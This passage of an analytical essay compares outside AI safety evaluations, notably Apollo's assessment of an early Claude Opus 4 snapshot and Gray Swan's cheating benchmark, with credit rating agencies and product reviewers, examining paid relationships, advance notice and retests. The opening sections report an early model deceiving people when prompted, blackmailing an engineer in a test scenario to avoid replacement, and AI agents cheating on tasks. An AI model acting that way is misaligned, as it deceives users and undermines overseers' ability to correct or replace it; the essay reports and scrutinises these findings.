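The accounts are compatible, because Apollo measured how readily the model would deceive people when its instructions encouraged that kind of reasoning, while Anthropic was mainly asking whether the model had secret goals of its own. But Anthropic's list of main findings, at the start of the chapter, doesn't mention Apollo or its advice, so someone who read only the list would get a much milder impression.

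In the printed summary, the phrase "the early Claude Opus 4 snapshot" (meaning a saved version) appears seven times in square brackets, evidently in place of another name for the model. The change is accurate and openly marked, and it prevents confusion with the released model. It also repeatedly reminds the reader that the finding concerns a version Anthropic had since changed.

One of Anthropic's two reasons for discounting the results was that Apollo's tests were artificial, and most of them told the model to pursue a goal at any cost. The criticism is fair, but Apollo had largely followed methods from its own published papers, so Anthropic could have known about the weakness before hiring the firm. Artificial tests also can't easily explain why the new model did so much worse than earlier ones. Anthropic accepted this and called the increase since its previous model "highly concerning".

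The other reason was that Anthropic had since fixed most of the problem. It found that it had accidentally left out of training the only set of examples dealing with harmful instructions of this kind. After it restored them and made several other changes, the model very rarely obeyed such instructions.

But nobody ran Apollo's tests on the final version, as Anthropic disclosed. Anthropic believed the behaviour was now normal, partly because of similar scenarios in its own automated audit, which produced 414 transcripts for the final model. The developer therefore judged for itself whether the problem found by the outside firm had gone away. Anthropic didn't explain why it hadn't asked Apollo to repeat the tests, though the launch schedule may have left no time.

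Anthropic wrote that it had "contracted with" Apollo, but didn't disclose a fee or say whether Apollo could have published the advice independently. If Apollo couldn't, the public learned of the advice only because Anthropic chose to publish it.

Anthropic deserves credit for that choice. It also published embarrassing results of its own, including one from a contrived scenario in which the model tried to blackmail an engineer in 84% of runs to avoid being replaced. Fortune (2025) covered both the blackmail and Apollo's advice, and noted that Google and OpenAI had recently drawn criticism for late or missing system cards. The next developer that receives such advice has less incentive to publish it, because it can expect headlines about a harsh finding, and journalists have much less to write about when there is no card.

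### What a retest can hide

Even if Apollo had repeated its tests, readers would have had to interpret a good result carefully. Suppose a model has 100 weaknesses and a red team finds 30 of them. The developer fixes 27 of the 30, and the red team tries the same attacks again. Ninety percent of the attacks now fail, but the model still has 73 of the 100 weaknesses.

More generally, if the red team finds a share *s* of the weaknesses and the developer fixes a share *r* of those, the retest will show an improvement of *r*, while the real improvement is

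*s* × *r*.

A good fix often does better than this, because it removes the common cause of many weaknesses, including some that nobody found. The developer and the firm can tell a broad fix from a narrow one only by trying new attacks. In this respect, Anthropic's own scenarios may have been a better check on the final Claude Opus 4 than an exact repeat of Apollo's. But Apollo could also have supplied new scenarios, and the result would then have come from someone other than the developer.

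Luck can also make a fix look effective. If a developer asks for a retest only when the first score is low, and publishes the new score, it inflates its result about as much as if it had picked the better of two private tests on Arena. This happens even if the fix does nothing and the red-team firm doesn't soften its findings.

### The case for private reports

Developers have good reasons to want the findings first. They can fix a model before millions of people use it, and a public report might tell attackers what to try. Anthropic says some of the information, such as details of training and computing, is also commercially sensitive. A firm that accepts confidentiality can get better access. Gray Swan's private tests sometimes use models without their usual safeguards, which a developer would be unlikely to allow in a public contest. A developer may also ask harder questions about its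 own model if it knows the answers won't appear in the press.

The disadvantage is that readers can't see what the developer removed. Suppose developers commission 100 outside tests and 30 find a serious problem. If the developers publish all 70 good results and only 10 of the bad ones, readers will see problems in 10 of 80 tests, or 12.5%, when the true rate is 30%. Readers also can't tell which of the 20 missing problems the developers may have fixed and which they may simply not want to discuss.

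Developers rarely announce their fixes in a way that others can trace. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by the Belfer Center in November 2026, examined 449 evaluation reports by governments, academics and evaluation organisations and identified 179 findings of significant risk. In 154 cases (86%), the company had not publicly documented a specific and proportionate response, such as a change to the model or a new safeguard, that it attributed to the finding.

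Companies may have acted on some of the 86% of findings with no documented response, because a company that quietly fixed a flaw without crediting the evaluator would be counted in that group. The reports were also public, and companies might respond more readily to firms they have hired. But there is little public evidence that private reporting leads to many repairs, so developers are asking to be trusted on the main benefit of the arrangement.

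Some of the confidentiality seems unnecessary. Apollo's published advice revealed no dangerous technique, and a firm can usually describe how serious a problem is without explaining how to cause it. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators with employee-like access try to verify or refute a developer's safety claims and report the results publicly.

### Gray Swan ranks its own customers

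Gray Swan also publishes findings under its own name. On December 1, 2026, it launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a website that compares models on 17 safety benchmarks, including one that measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, at 0.8%, and that models from OpenAI and Anthropic had the seven lowest rates.

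Both companies are Gray Swan's customers. In a company announcement, *Gray Swan, The AI Security Company Trusted by Every Major Frontier Lab*, Link (2026) names Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta as users of Gray Swan's platform and says that 11 recent system cards cite its work. Gray Swan's co-founder Zico Kolter also sits on OpenAI's board, according to PulseAugur, a site that publishes AI-written news summaries.

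But Google DeepMind also uses Gray Swan to test its models, and it, Anthropic, Meta and the startup Reflection AI sponsored $300,000 in prizes for a Gray Swan contest that autumn. Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash still cheated in 62.8% of runs, so being a customer doesn't guarantee a good score. Customers that spend more might get better treatment, but neither Kahn nor Link gives the amounts, and there is no evidence that Gray Swan adjusted any result.

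The cheating score is an average over 25 scenarios, so each scenario accounts for at most 4 percentage points. The seven leading models scored between 0.8% and 8.0%, the highest of these being Gemini 4 Neon, another Google model. If a developer's complaint led Gray Swan to re-mark one scenario, the order of those seven could change, but Gemini 3.8 Flash would still be far behind them.

Customers may have gained more from the tests they bought before release. Link writes that developers have built Gray Swan's benchmarks into their safety checks on unreleased models. If those benchmarks resemble the ones in the tracker, a customer could find and fix its model's flaws early and earn a better public score. The public would benefit from a safer model. A rival without a contract would not have had the same chance to prepare, and its score would make it look more careless.

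It is unclear whether the developers saw their tracker results in advance. Gray Swan lists an independence policy, a way to report errors and a log of changes, and it promises to publish every result. Outsiders can therefore complain about a score, but Gray Swan keeps the test questions private so that developers can't train on them. This would make it hard for outsiders to identify a faulty scenario, as it was for OpenAI's rivals with FrontierMath. A customer that had used similar tests might know where to look for faults.

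According to the log, Gray Swan added a "Meta credit" to the cheating benchmark on December 2, the day after the launch. The credit might mean that Meta contributed work or money to a test used to rank its competitors, but there are no details in the entry. In the same update, Gray Swan added results for a version of Nvidia's Nemotron model labelled "Gray Swan Cygnet". If Gray Swan helped make that version safer, it is now evaluating its own work.

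Gray Swan also sells software that protects companies from misbehaving AI agents, and alarming scores are good advertising for it. This gives the firm a reason to exaggerate the danger, as well as a reason to be lenient with the developers who are its customers. The two motives needn't cancel out, since Gray Swan could report a serious problem in the industry and good results for its best customers.

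AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) asks that evaluators working inside a developer have no other significant business with it, which would exclude most red-team firms with paying contracts from this role. Gray Swan could make its ranking easier to trust without giving up its customers by publishing, for each model, whether the developer had paid for tests before release and whether it saw the score early. Readers could then check whether the models Gray Swan had tested privately do better on its public benchmarks than similar models it hadn't.

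## Credit ratings: advance notice and appeals for the companies that pay

Gray Swan has only recently begun to rank its customers in public, but credit rating agencies have been grading theirs since about 1970, so economists have had time to measure how payment affects the grades. A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay its debts in full and on time. The scale runs from AAA, the safest, down to D, for borrowers that have defaulted. Plus and minus signs divide most of the letters into smaller steps called notches. Borrowers with lower ratings usually pay more interest.

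Investors originally paid for ratings. In 1909 John Moody published a book that graded most listed American railroad bonds, using mainly public information. According to *The Value of Ratings*, when Moody graded a bond lower than its market price implied, investors demanded a higher return on it. Borrowers therefore had a reason to care about their grades long before they paid for them. Moody's began charging issuers (the companies and governments that sell bonds) in 1970, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed in July 1974. One common explanation is that photocopiers let investors share a single subscription. Another is that the 1970 bankruptcy of the Penn Central railroad made borrowers more eager to prove they were financially sound.

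This arrangement, known as issuer-pays, is still the usual one. In the European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 462/2013* (2013), lawmakers wrote that issuer-pays gives an agency an incentive to rate issuers generously to keep their business. They also worried that an agency might grow too sympathetic to a client after many years, even if the client never threatened to leave.

### From the committee to publication

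S&P Global Ratings (2017) describes how it rates American cities, schools, hospitals and other public borrowers. The borrower requests a rating, two analysts study its accounts and question its managers, and a committee of analysts votes. S&P keeps outsiders and its own sales staff out of the committee and forbids analysts from discussing fees with anyone.

An analyst then tells the borrower the result and lets it check the draft report for misleading statements and confidential information. The borrower typically has two business hours to reply. S&P says this isn't an editorial review, and it may publish if the borrower is unavailable. The borrower can also appeal the rating if it thinks S&P misapplied its criteria or made an analytical mistake, or if it has important new information. S&P rejects appeals that seem intended only to delay publication.

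European Union law sets a minimum notice period that agencies must give every rated company before publishing a rating. It was 12 hours under the 2009 regulation, and lawmakers extended it to a full working day in 2013. ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, interprets this as at least 24 hours, starting during the company's working hours (*Disclosure and Presentation of Credit Ratings*, 2023). If an agency emails a company on Friday night, the period starts on Monday morning and the agency can publish on Tuesday morning. It can publish sooner if the company confirms that it has found no factual errors. The United States has no equivalent minimum.

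Some smaller agencies allow more time. Capital Intelligence Ratings (2026) typically gives companies five business days to comment on an advance copy. The Islamic International Rating Agency (IIRA) in Bahrain allows two days for an appeal and another ten for new information.

| Agency or rule | Time the rated company has | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| S&P, US public borrowers | Typically two business hours to check the draft | Report misleading statements; appeal over misapplied criteria, mistakes or new information |
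| EU minimum | 24 hours, starting in working hours | Report factual errors |
| Capital Intelligence | Typically five business days, or one for an urgent review | Appeal with new information or clear evidence of an oversight |
| IIRA | Two days to appeal, ten to supply new information | Appeal; refuse publication of a first rating |

IIRA publishes a client's first rating only if the client approves, so the client can keep an embarrassing one from the public. Once the client has a public rating, IIRA publishes later ratings without its consent, so it can't hide a downgrade. The other three arrangements are closer to showing the client a courtesy draft. They are also far quicker than METR's investigation of OpenAI, in which OpenAI commented on drafts four times over more than three weeks. Agencies have to be quick because traders could profit from early news of a downgrade.

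### Who can report an error

Companies can often get advance notice and appeal even if they pay nothing. Capital Intelligence accepts appeals about ratings that nobody ordered, and the European Union's notice period also covers such ratings. Investors and the rated company's rivals can't do either before publication. The EU's *Regulation (EC) No 1060/2009* (2009) allows agency staff to tell only the rated company and related parties about an upcoming rating. This helps prevent insider trading, but it also means that, before publication, an agency hears about its mistakes mainly from people who want a better rating.

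CareEdge Global Ratings has written this imbalance into its rules. Its *Policy for Appeal by Issuers* requires an issuer that appeals to submit new information that could reduce the risks or increase the strengths identified in the rating. Unfavorable information wouldn't qualify, though an issuer would have no reason to appeal on that basis anyway.

Infomerics, an Indian rating agency, sends appeals about weaker borrowers to an external committee under its *Policy for Appeal by Issuers/Borrowers*. Capital Intelligence tries to invite at least one senior analyst who had no part in the original rating to hear an appeal. Bringing in new people helps protect against weak arguments, but neither policy gives investors a chance to argue that the original rating was too high.

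Investors can complain after publication, sell the bond, or subscribe to an agency that investors pay. They can also comment on the general criteria behind the ratings, as S&P Global Ratings' *Commenting on Criteria* explains. That could matter more than a single appeal, because changing a criterion can affect hundreds of ratings. But commenting on criteria doesn't help an investor who thinks S&P has misapplied a sound criterion to one company.

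American rules rely heavily on disclosure. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, requires agencies to state with each rating whether the issuer paid for it and whether the payer recently bought other services. Its Rule 17g-5 also forbids an agency to rate a product it helped design. For structured debt, which banks build out of many smaller loans or bonds, the rule requires the issuer to put the information it gives its chosen agency on a password-protected website. Rival agencies can use this information to produce their own ratings, which gives critics nearly equal access, although they must do the work without a fee.

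Rules adopted by the SEC (2014) require issuers and underwriters of asset-backed securities, a broad class of structured debt, to publish the findings of any outside due diligence report they obtain. They can't legally commission several reports and publish only the most flattering.

### S&P's $2 trillion mistake

The best-known test of advance notice involved the US government, which did not pay for its rating. On August 5, 2011, S&P sent the Treasury a draft announcement that it was lowering the country's rating from AAA to AA+. Within hours, Treasury officials found an error of about $2 trillion.

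Congress had just passed a law to reduce deficits by about $2.1 trillion over ten years, measured against a forecast in which much of government spending grew roughly with inflation. S&P had subtracted those savings from a forecast in which that spending grew as fast as the economy, so it overestimated the debt. The correction reduced projected net government debt in 2021 from $22.1 trillion to $20.1 trillion, or from 93% to 85% of GDP.

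S&P accepted the correction, revised its announcement and published the downgrade that evening. The Treasury complained that S&P had replaced an economic reason for its decision with a political one. S&P replied that it looks mainly three to five years ahead, so the error didn't affect the decision. The correction lowered projected debt for 2015 only from 81% to 79% of the economy. S&P also said it had been concerned all along about politicians' inability to agree on a plan.

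S&P's explanation is plausible. It had warned in July of at least an even chance of a downgrade within 90 days, so its decision didn't suddenly arise from the faulty figure. But someone who read only the final announcement would not have known that an important number had changed that afternoon. The public learned about the change because the Treasury was angry enough to publicise it. A company in the same position might prefer to keep quiet, especially if it had to deal with S&P again the following year.

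The government hadn't ordered the rating, which S&P labelled unsolicited, and it paid no fee. S&P still showed the government the draft and corrected the error, so payment isn't necessary for a hearing. The case can't show whether a paying client would have got more. S&P might have been more reluctant to downgrade a large customer, or it might have treated one the same way.

The government did have other ways to pressure S&P. In 2013 the Justice Department sued the agency over its ratings of structured debt before the financial crisis, and S&P alleged that the suit was retaliation for the downgrade. S&P retracted the allegation when it settled the case for $1.375 billion in 2015.

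Budget analysts outside the government could also have found the mistake if they'd had the draft, since the forecasts were public. If S&P had instead understated the debt by $2 trillion, the Treasury would have had little reason to mention it.

### Ratings rose when S&P began charging issuers

S&P began charging bond issuers for ratings in July 1974, about four years after Moody's did. The two agencies often rated the same bonds, and *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compares their ratings of corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. Moody's gave higher ratings before S&P began charging. S&P's ratings then rose until they no longer differed from Moody's. A change in the economy would probably have affected both agencies, so it can't easily explain why the gap closed.

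The average increase was about 20% of a rating category, equivalent to S&P raising one bond in five by a full category. This increase reduced the interest rate by roughly 0.1 percentage points and saved the issuer about $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars. It appeared only among bonds whose issuers probably paid higher fees or had more to gain from a higher rating. Jiang and colleagues concluded that paying for ratings gave issuers bargaining power.

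*The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) examines the same switch and offers a more favourable interpretation. Issuers may share more private information with an agency they pay. Companies that issuer-paid agencies rated more optimistically tended to be more profitable later. After they began charging issuers, these agencies also became more accurate and timely at predicting defaults, relative to investor-paid agencies. S&P's ratings might therefore have risen because it had previously been too pessimistic about some companies.

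Both interpretations could be partly right. In the earlier example of two AI developers, A's corrections made its score exactly right much more often than B's, but still left it too high on average. Something similar could happen if issuers gave S&P private information but shared good news more readily than bad. S&P would then know more about every company, but would still have a more complete picture of the reasons to raise a rating than of the reasons to lower it.

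Neither study separates the effect of appeals from other causes. S&P's committees could have become more generous in their initial decisions, before any issuer saw the result. For appeals alone to explain the increase, S&P would have had to raise the equivalent of one bond in five by a full category after issuers objected. That seems like a lot for a procedure that agencies now describe as limited to mistakes and new information, though S&P's rules in the 1970s may have been looser.

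### Negotiating before the rating exists

Issuers of structured debt could argue about a rating before they received it. A collateralised debt obligation, or CDO, is a pool of loans or bonds that a bank divides into layers called tranches. Losses hit the bottom tranche first, so the top one is the safest and usually gets the AAA rating. Banks wanted large AAA tranches because investors accept a lower return on them.

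*Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (Griffin and Tang, 2009) examines 916 CDOs issued between 1997 and 2007, using records from one of the three largest rating agencies. The agency's mathematical model estimated how much of each CDO deserved an AAA rating. Griffin and Tang defined an adjustment as the share actually rated AAA minus the model's estimate, and found that 84% of adjustments were upward. On average, the agency rated an additional 12.1% of the CDO as AAA.

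The agency's upward adjustments were largest for the CDOs with the lowest model results. In the lowest fifth, an average of 42.6% of the deal qualified for an AAA rating under the model, but the agency gave that rating to 69.4%. On a $500 million CDO, that would raise the amount of AAA debt from $213 million to $347 million. In the highest fifth, the average adjustment was close to zero.

An upward adjustment can be justified, since a model can miss things that an experienced analyst knows. But the researchers found that the manager's experience, insurance and other protections didn't explain the adjustments. The CDOs with larger adjustments also had more downgrades by July 2009. If the agency had been correcting errors in its model, those CDOs should have done about as well as others with the same ratings. The published version of the paper, Griffin and Tang (2012), reports the same pattern.

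The model's inputs were also lenient. Only 1.4% of AAA-rated CDOs issued before April 2007 met the agency's stated default standard for that rating, and most met only the AA standard. The researchers estimated that without the adjustments and with the proper standard, the AAA tranches would have received BBB on average. The difference in value for the whole sample was about $86 billion.

Griffin and Tang also describe how a bank could influence a rating. It had free access to the agency's software, so it often knew the model's likely result before requesting a rating. The bank and the agency could then discuss the assumptions. If they couldn't agree, the bank could pay a small fee to end the contract and try another agency. None of this would appear in a record of formal appeals. But the data don't show which adjustments a bank asked for, so some may have come from analysts who believed the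 model was too strict.

### Rating shopping and catering

Issuers can also get a better rating without persuading an agency to change one. In rating shopping, an issuer obtains preliminary opinions from several agencies and hires the most generous, much as a developer on Chatbot Arena could test several models and publish the best score. Suppose three agencies are each equally likely to rate a bond one notch too high or one notch too low, independently of the others. The highest rating will be too low only if all three are, which happens one time in eight. The published rating will therefore be three quarters of a notch too high on average, even though each agency is unbiased.

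Shopping can also lead an agency to relax its standards in advance if it knows that a strict opinion will lose it the business. Economists call this catering. *Rating Shopping or Catering?* compares the two explanations for CDO ratings. Tranches rated AAA by both S&P and Moody's defaulted more often than those with a single AAA rating. If banks had only been picking the more lenient agency, the tranches with two AAA ratings should have been safer. Agencies also went further above their own model's result when their competitor's assumptions were more lenient. Both findings suggest that catering was an important part of the problem.

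European rules address shopping by requiring agencies to disclose which issuers have submitted debt for an initial review, even if the issuer then hires another agency. This reveals abandoned reviews, but it can't reveal catering, because every agency may already have relaxed its standards. The regulation (European Union, 2024) also exempts private ratings, which an agency provides only to the person who ordered them and which aren't meant for publication. An issuer could therefore buy several private ratings to find out which agency would rate it highest.

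### Indian clients who buy other services

The researchers who studied S&P's switch had to infer which issuers paid more. *Non-rating revenue and conflicts of interest* (Baghai and Becker, 2018) uses much better information on payments. Since 2010, Indian rating agencies have had to disclose which rated companies also pay them for other services, such as consulting and risk management. The paper covers 26,760 annual ratings of 7,083 companies, only 473 of which bought other services at any point.

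Clients who bought other services had ratings about three notches higher than companies in similar industries that didn't. Most of that difference arose because safer companies were much more likely to buy consulting, and had little to do with influence. AAA companies bought it in about 31% of cases, while those below investment grade (BB+ or lower) did so in less than 1%.

To deal with this, Baghai and Becker compared the ratings that different agencies gave the same company in the same year. An agency that sold the company other services rated it about 0.3 notches higher, on average, than agencies that didn't. Simply comparing clients with other companies would have exaggerated this effect about tenfold. Ratings also tended to be higher the more the client paid for other services.

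The remaining 0.3 notches could still reflect better information, because an agency that advises a company may learn things other agencies don't know. The researchers tested this by looking at defaults. If the agency had learned that its clients were safer than they looked, those clients should have defaulted no more often than other companies with the same rating. But they defaulted more often, and the gap grew with the size of the payments. This is fairly strong evidence that payment made ratings less accurate as well as higher.

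The median client paid only about half a million rupees a year, roughly $10,000, for other services. The effect was particularly large near thresholds such as BBB−, the lowest investment-grade rating, where one notch can determine whether an investor is allowed to buy the debt. An agency unsure between two ratings could help a client a great deal there without making an obviously unreasonable decision.

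Agencies sell rating assessments, in which a company asks what would happen to its rating if it merged with a competitor or bought back shares. In 2001, Robin Monro-Davies, then chief executive of the agency Fitch, warned that if an agency promises a company AAA, "it becomes more difficult to change your mind afterwards." The company has then made its case before the official process begins, and the agency would have to contradict itself to give a different rating.

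The study concerns payments on top of the rating fee, which the companies generally paid too. It can't show how clients got higher ratings. They might have won more appeals, had more patient analysts, or benefited from a committee that knew they were valuable. European law is stricter than Indian law about selling other services to rated companies. Agencies in the EU may not advise a company they rate on its legal structure, assets, liabilities or activities, and must disclose any other services they sell it.

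### Slower downgrades

A rating that falls too late can cost an investor as much as one that was too high from the start. In *Estimating the Costs of Issuer-Paid Credit Ratings* (2013), Cornaggia and Cornaggia compared Moody's with Rapid Ratings, an agency that sells its ratings to subscribers. Moody's changed its ratings less often but was slower to recognise that a company might default. This was partly deliberate, because many investors dislike ratings that change every month. They adjusted for Moody's preference for stability and still found a delay. Rapid Ratings was also better at ranking companies from safest to riskiest.

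The two agencies in this comparison differ in many ways besides who pays them, and Rapid Ratings may simply have had a better method. Qin and Zhou (2025), in *Are investor-paid credit ratings superior?*, later compared three issuer-paid agencies with Egan-Jones, which investors pay. S&P's ratings were stricter and more accurate than those of Egan-Jones, while Fitch's were more lenient and no more accurate. Both S&P and Fitch charge issuers, so payment alone can't explain the difference between them.

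Egan-Jones and Rapid Ratings both updated their ratings more often. That fits the idea that issuer-paid agencies are slower, but the delay needn't come from appeals. S&P usually reviews a public borrower's rating around the time of its annual accounts, and the notice periods last hours or days. A delay of several months would have to come from an agency being reluctant to start a review or reach an unwelcome decision.

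### The missing figures on appeals

The best evidence would be figures on how many issuers appeal, how many succeed, and how much their ratings change, but no regulator appears to publish them. The SEC's staff could probably collect these figures, since they regularly examine rating agencies and read their internal records. Their published findings concern other failures. Carrier Management (2013) reports that examiners found agencies letting analysts discuss fees with issuers and keeping incomplete records, which might be the records a study of appeals would need.

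ThinkAdvisor's *SEC Credit Ratings Exam Report Details Compliance Snafus* (2018) reports that examiners also found an agency that had received an outsider's allegation that it withdrew a rating "for self-serving purposes". The agency neither recorded the allegation nor treated it as a complaint. This is only one case, and the allegation may have been false. An issuer that appeals to Capital Intelligence, by contrast, gets a written memorandum about its arguments and, if the appeal is valid, a new committee meeting.

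Rating agencies in Europe must state in their announcements whether they showed a rating to the issuer before publication and whether they then amended it. Moody's, for example, often writes that it made no amendment. Capital Intelligence promises to disclose when an appeal has changed a public rating. A researcher could collect thousands of these statements and compare how often agencies amend ratings for issuers that pay and for issuers with unsolicited ratings.

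The count would be informative even though it would leave out failed appeals. If agencies amended 5% of ratings for paying issuers and 1% for the others, the gap would justify a closer look, but it wouldn't prove favouritism, because paying issuers also share more information and may find more real mistakes. Researchers could then follow the amended ratings for several years, as Baghai and Becker did with consulting clients. If those companies defaulted more often than others with the same rating, their appeals would probably have made the ratings less accurate.

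### The case for issuer-pays

Agencies usually defend issuer-pays by pointing to their reputation, arguing that investors would ignore an agency that sold good ratings and issuers would then stop paying for them. Reputation should protect ratings best when an agency has many clients and can afford to lose any one of them. S&P provides more than a million ratings worldwide, and EU rules make agencies name any client that supplies more than 5% of their revenue. Reputation gave weaker protection in structured debt, where a few banks brought a large share of the business. AI evaluators are in a similar position, because only a few developers build the most advanced models.

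Reputation also did not prevent the inflated ratings of the 2000s. According to *Credit Rating Inflation* (2025), both S&P and Moody's settled with the US government over their ratings of mortgage-backed debt. They remain the two largest agencies, which suggests customers either forgave them or had few alternatives.

Another defence is that the public gets the ratings for free. When investors pay, the agency has to keep its ratings from people who haven't subscribed, or nobody would subscribe. S&P publishes its public ratings on its website, so a small investor, a journalist or a rival company can read them and complain. Investors also have interests of their own, since a fund that already owns a bond doesn't want it downgraded. That fund may be a more important customer to an investor-paid agency than any issuer is to S&P.

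Removing the fee might also do less than critics expect. stories.finance's *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings* looks at the two years from July 2007, when banks issued almost no new debt backed by subprime mortgages (loans to riskier home buyers). S&P had no new fees to win in that market, yet it kept its ratings too high on debt it was already monitoring. It may have wanted to avoid admitting earlier mistakes by downgrading that debt, and it would have had that motive whoever paid for the ratings.

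Finally, issuers catch errors before they mislead anyone, as the Treasury did in 2011. This is a good reason to show the rated company a draft, but not really a reason to charge the company. The Treasury found the mistake without paying anything, and Capital Intelligence hears appeals from companies that never ordered a rating.

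## Product reviews: advertisers, paying members and the power to dispute

Product reviewers, like rating agencies, can take money from the companies they judge or from the people who rely on their judgments. Consumer Reports, an American nonprofit founded in 1936, buys the products it tests and accepts no advertising. Many magazines sell advertising to companies whose products they recommend. Yelp, a website where customers review local businesses, sells advertising to those businesses. Economists have studied whether magazines give advertisers better coverage and whether Yelp hides bad reviews of its advertisers. There is much less evidence on whether advertisers win more disputes.

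### Consumer Reports buys what it tests

According to Consumer Reports' *Research & Testing*, the organisation's shoppers, some of them anonymous, pay full retail price and accept no free samples. A manufacturer therefore can't supply a specially prepared unit or block a test by refusing access, though an AI developer can do either with an unreleased model. Consumer Reports expects to spend more than $30 million a year on testing and reviews, most of it from members and donors.

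Consumer Reports takes some money from manufacturers. Retail Brew's *Why Consumer Reports lifted its decades-long ban on mentioning ratings in ads* (2024) reports that Consumer Reports began licensing whole articles to brands around 2016. After a pilot in 2020, it also let them pay to use a "CR Recommended" mark in advertisements. YGS, the company that sells these licences, charged $7,500 per model during the pilot for six months' use on a manufacturer's website and social media. LG, an appliance maker, has listed 29 recommended products on its site. At the pilot price, licensing the mark for all of them would cost $435,000 a year. Consumer Reports doesn't disclose what brands pay now.

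Consumer Reports' *Fighting for Safety, Health, and Fairness* nonetheless describes the organisation as "funded entirely by members and donors, not advertisers or corporations". That is hard to reconcile with the licence fees, or with the data subscriptions it sells to manufacturers.

The licence terms limit selective quotation. An advertisement must carry a code that links to a short review listing the product's faults, and a brand that licenses a comparison chart must show its competitors' scores too. Consumer Reports (2021) promised to revoke a recommendation if a product becomes unsafe or underperforms. But it can sell the mark only for products it recommends, which gives it a reason to recommend more of them. There is no evidence that it has lowered its standards. The pilot covered only a few product categories, so a researcher could check whether the share of recommended products rose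 faster in those categories than in others after June 2020.

### The Tesla retest

In May 2018, before the mark existed, Consumer Reports declined to recommend Tesla's new Model 3. The car needed 152 feet to stop from 60 miles per hour, seven feet more than a Ford F-150 pickup. According to Green Car Reports, the car had stopped in 131 feet on the first attempt, but the testers couldn't repeat this, even after letting the brakes cool overnight. They then borrowed a second Model 3 from a private owner and got almost identical results.

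Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, promised a fix on Twitter the day the review appeared. Consumer Reports' *Tesla Model 3 braking* (2018) says that Musk spoke at length by phone the next evening with the organisation's director of auto testing, Jake Fisher, and blamed the calibration of the braking software. Fisher said the team would retest the car if Tesla could fix it remotely. Tesla sent out an update about a week after the review, and the car then stopped in 133 feet. On May 30, nine days after the original review, Consumer Reports recommended the car.

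The improvement was large. If the brakes slow a car at a steady rate, its speed falls with the square root of the distance it still needs. At the point where the updated car had stopped, the old version would still have been travelling at

60 × √(19/152) ≈ 21 miles per hour.

Consumer Reports changed its recommendation because Tesla had changed the car, not because Tesla persuaded it that the 152-foot result was wrong. That result was correct for the car as sold. Consumer Reports also ran the retest itself, whereas Anthropic relied on its own tests to judge whether it had fixed the behaviour that Apollo found in Claude Opus 4.

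The testers' complaints about the wind noise, stiff ride, rear seat and touch-screen controls remained. Musk said that newer cars already had improvements to the first three, so Consumer Reports rented one from Tesla to look at the changes. But it doesn't use rented cars in formal testing, so Tesla couldn't raise its score by supplying a better car.

### Whether a smaller company could expect the same

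Tesla hadn't paid for the review, so a fee can't explain why Consumer Reports heard its case so quickly. It probably helped that Consumer Reports already owned the car and could install the fix without buying anything. The novelty of the fix probably helped too, since Fisher had tested more than 1,000 cars and had never seen a remote update improve a car's performance on the track. The two organisations had also been through something similar in 2016, when Tesla fixed a safety problem with its self-parking feature within a week of hearing about it from Consumer Reports.

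Tesla's fame may also have helped. *Consumer Reports Reverses Its Decision on Tesla Model 3* (Korosec, 2018) reported that Tesla's shares rose nearly 3.5% after the new recommendation, so the retest itself was news. Still, Consumer Reports says it often discusses its findings with manufacturers, and the phone call alone wasn't special treatment.

A smaller company with a downloadable fix might get a quick retest as well. If it had to replace a motor instead, it would have to change its production line, and Consumer Reports would then have to buy the new version in a shop. Retail Brew reports that licences tend to renew annually, when Consumer Reports reviews a product category again, so the company might wait months for a better score. A large manufacturer with a faulty motor would face the same delay. This suggests much of Tesla's advantage was technical, though nobody seems to have compared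 how long large and small companies wait for a retest.

Retests prompted by a company's promise of a fix also favour the company, because a chief executive would be unlikely to call Consumer Reports about an update that had made the brakes worse. Consumer Reports says it will keep evaluating updates, but it would have to discover such a problem without the manufacturer's help.

Companies that attacked the findings had less success. Sharper Image sued Consumers Union in 2003 over reports that its Ionic Breeze air purifier was ineffective. The product line had supplied 16% of the retailer's sales in 2001 (Parloff, 2004). A judge dismissed the suit, ruling that there was "no reasonable probability" of the company proving its case. Sharper Image later paid $525,000 towards Consumers Union's legal fees and other costs, according to Boehland's *Sharper Image Drops Lawsuit Against Consumers Union*.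 The carmaker Suzuki also sued and obtained a published "clarification" and an acknowledgement of its stated commitment to safe design, but no money. Few small companies could afford such a lawsuit.

### Magazines that recommend their advertisers' funds

Mutual funds, which pool many investors' money, are useful for studying the influence of advertising because their costs and returns are public. Reuter and Zitzewitz (2005), in *Do Ads Influence Editors?*, examined recommendations from 1997 to 2002 in three personal finance magazines and two newspapers. These were five of the six publications that earned most from mutual fund advertising. In simplified form, their model was

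chance of a mention = *γ* × advertising in that publication over the past year + effects of other characteristics.

The other characteristics included the fund's past returns, fees, size and independent star rating, and its parent company's total advertising spending. If advertising in a publication doesn't influence its recommendations, *γ* should be zero. The table shows an average fund's chance of a favourable mention in a given month and the increase associated with $1 million of advertising by its parent company.

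| Publication | Share of its advertising revenue from mutual funds | Average fund's chance of a favourable mention | Increase per $1 million of advertising |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Kiplinger's Personal Finance* | 28% | 0.08% | 0.1 percentage points |
| *SmartMoney* | 16% | 0.2% | 0.2 percentage points |
| *Money* | 15% | 0.5% | 0.2 percentage points |
| *Wall Street Journal* | 3.8% | Not comparable; mostly news | None found |
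| *New York Times* | 1.1% | Not given | None found |

The chances are small because there are thousands of funds, but the effect on the published lists was noticeable. Without that effect, eight or nine of the 100 funds on *Money*'s annual list would have been different. In *Kiplinger's* and *SmartMoney*, more than a fifth of the favourable mentions would have gone to different funds.

Reuter and Zitzewitz tried to rule out the possibility that companies advertise in magazines whose readers already like their funds. They used a company's advertising in two of the magazines to predict its advertising in the third, and got similar results. They also found that companies that started advertising in *Money* in the six months before it published its list were more likely to appear on it. Without an experiment they couldn't exclude every other explanation, but they considered advertisers' influence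 the most likely one.

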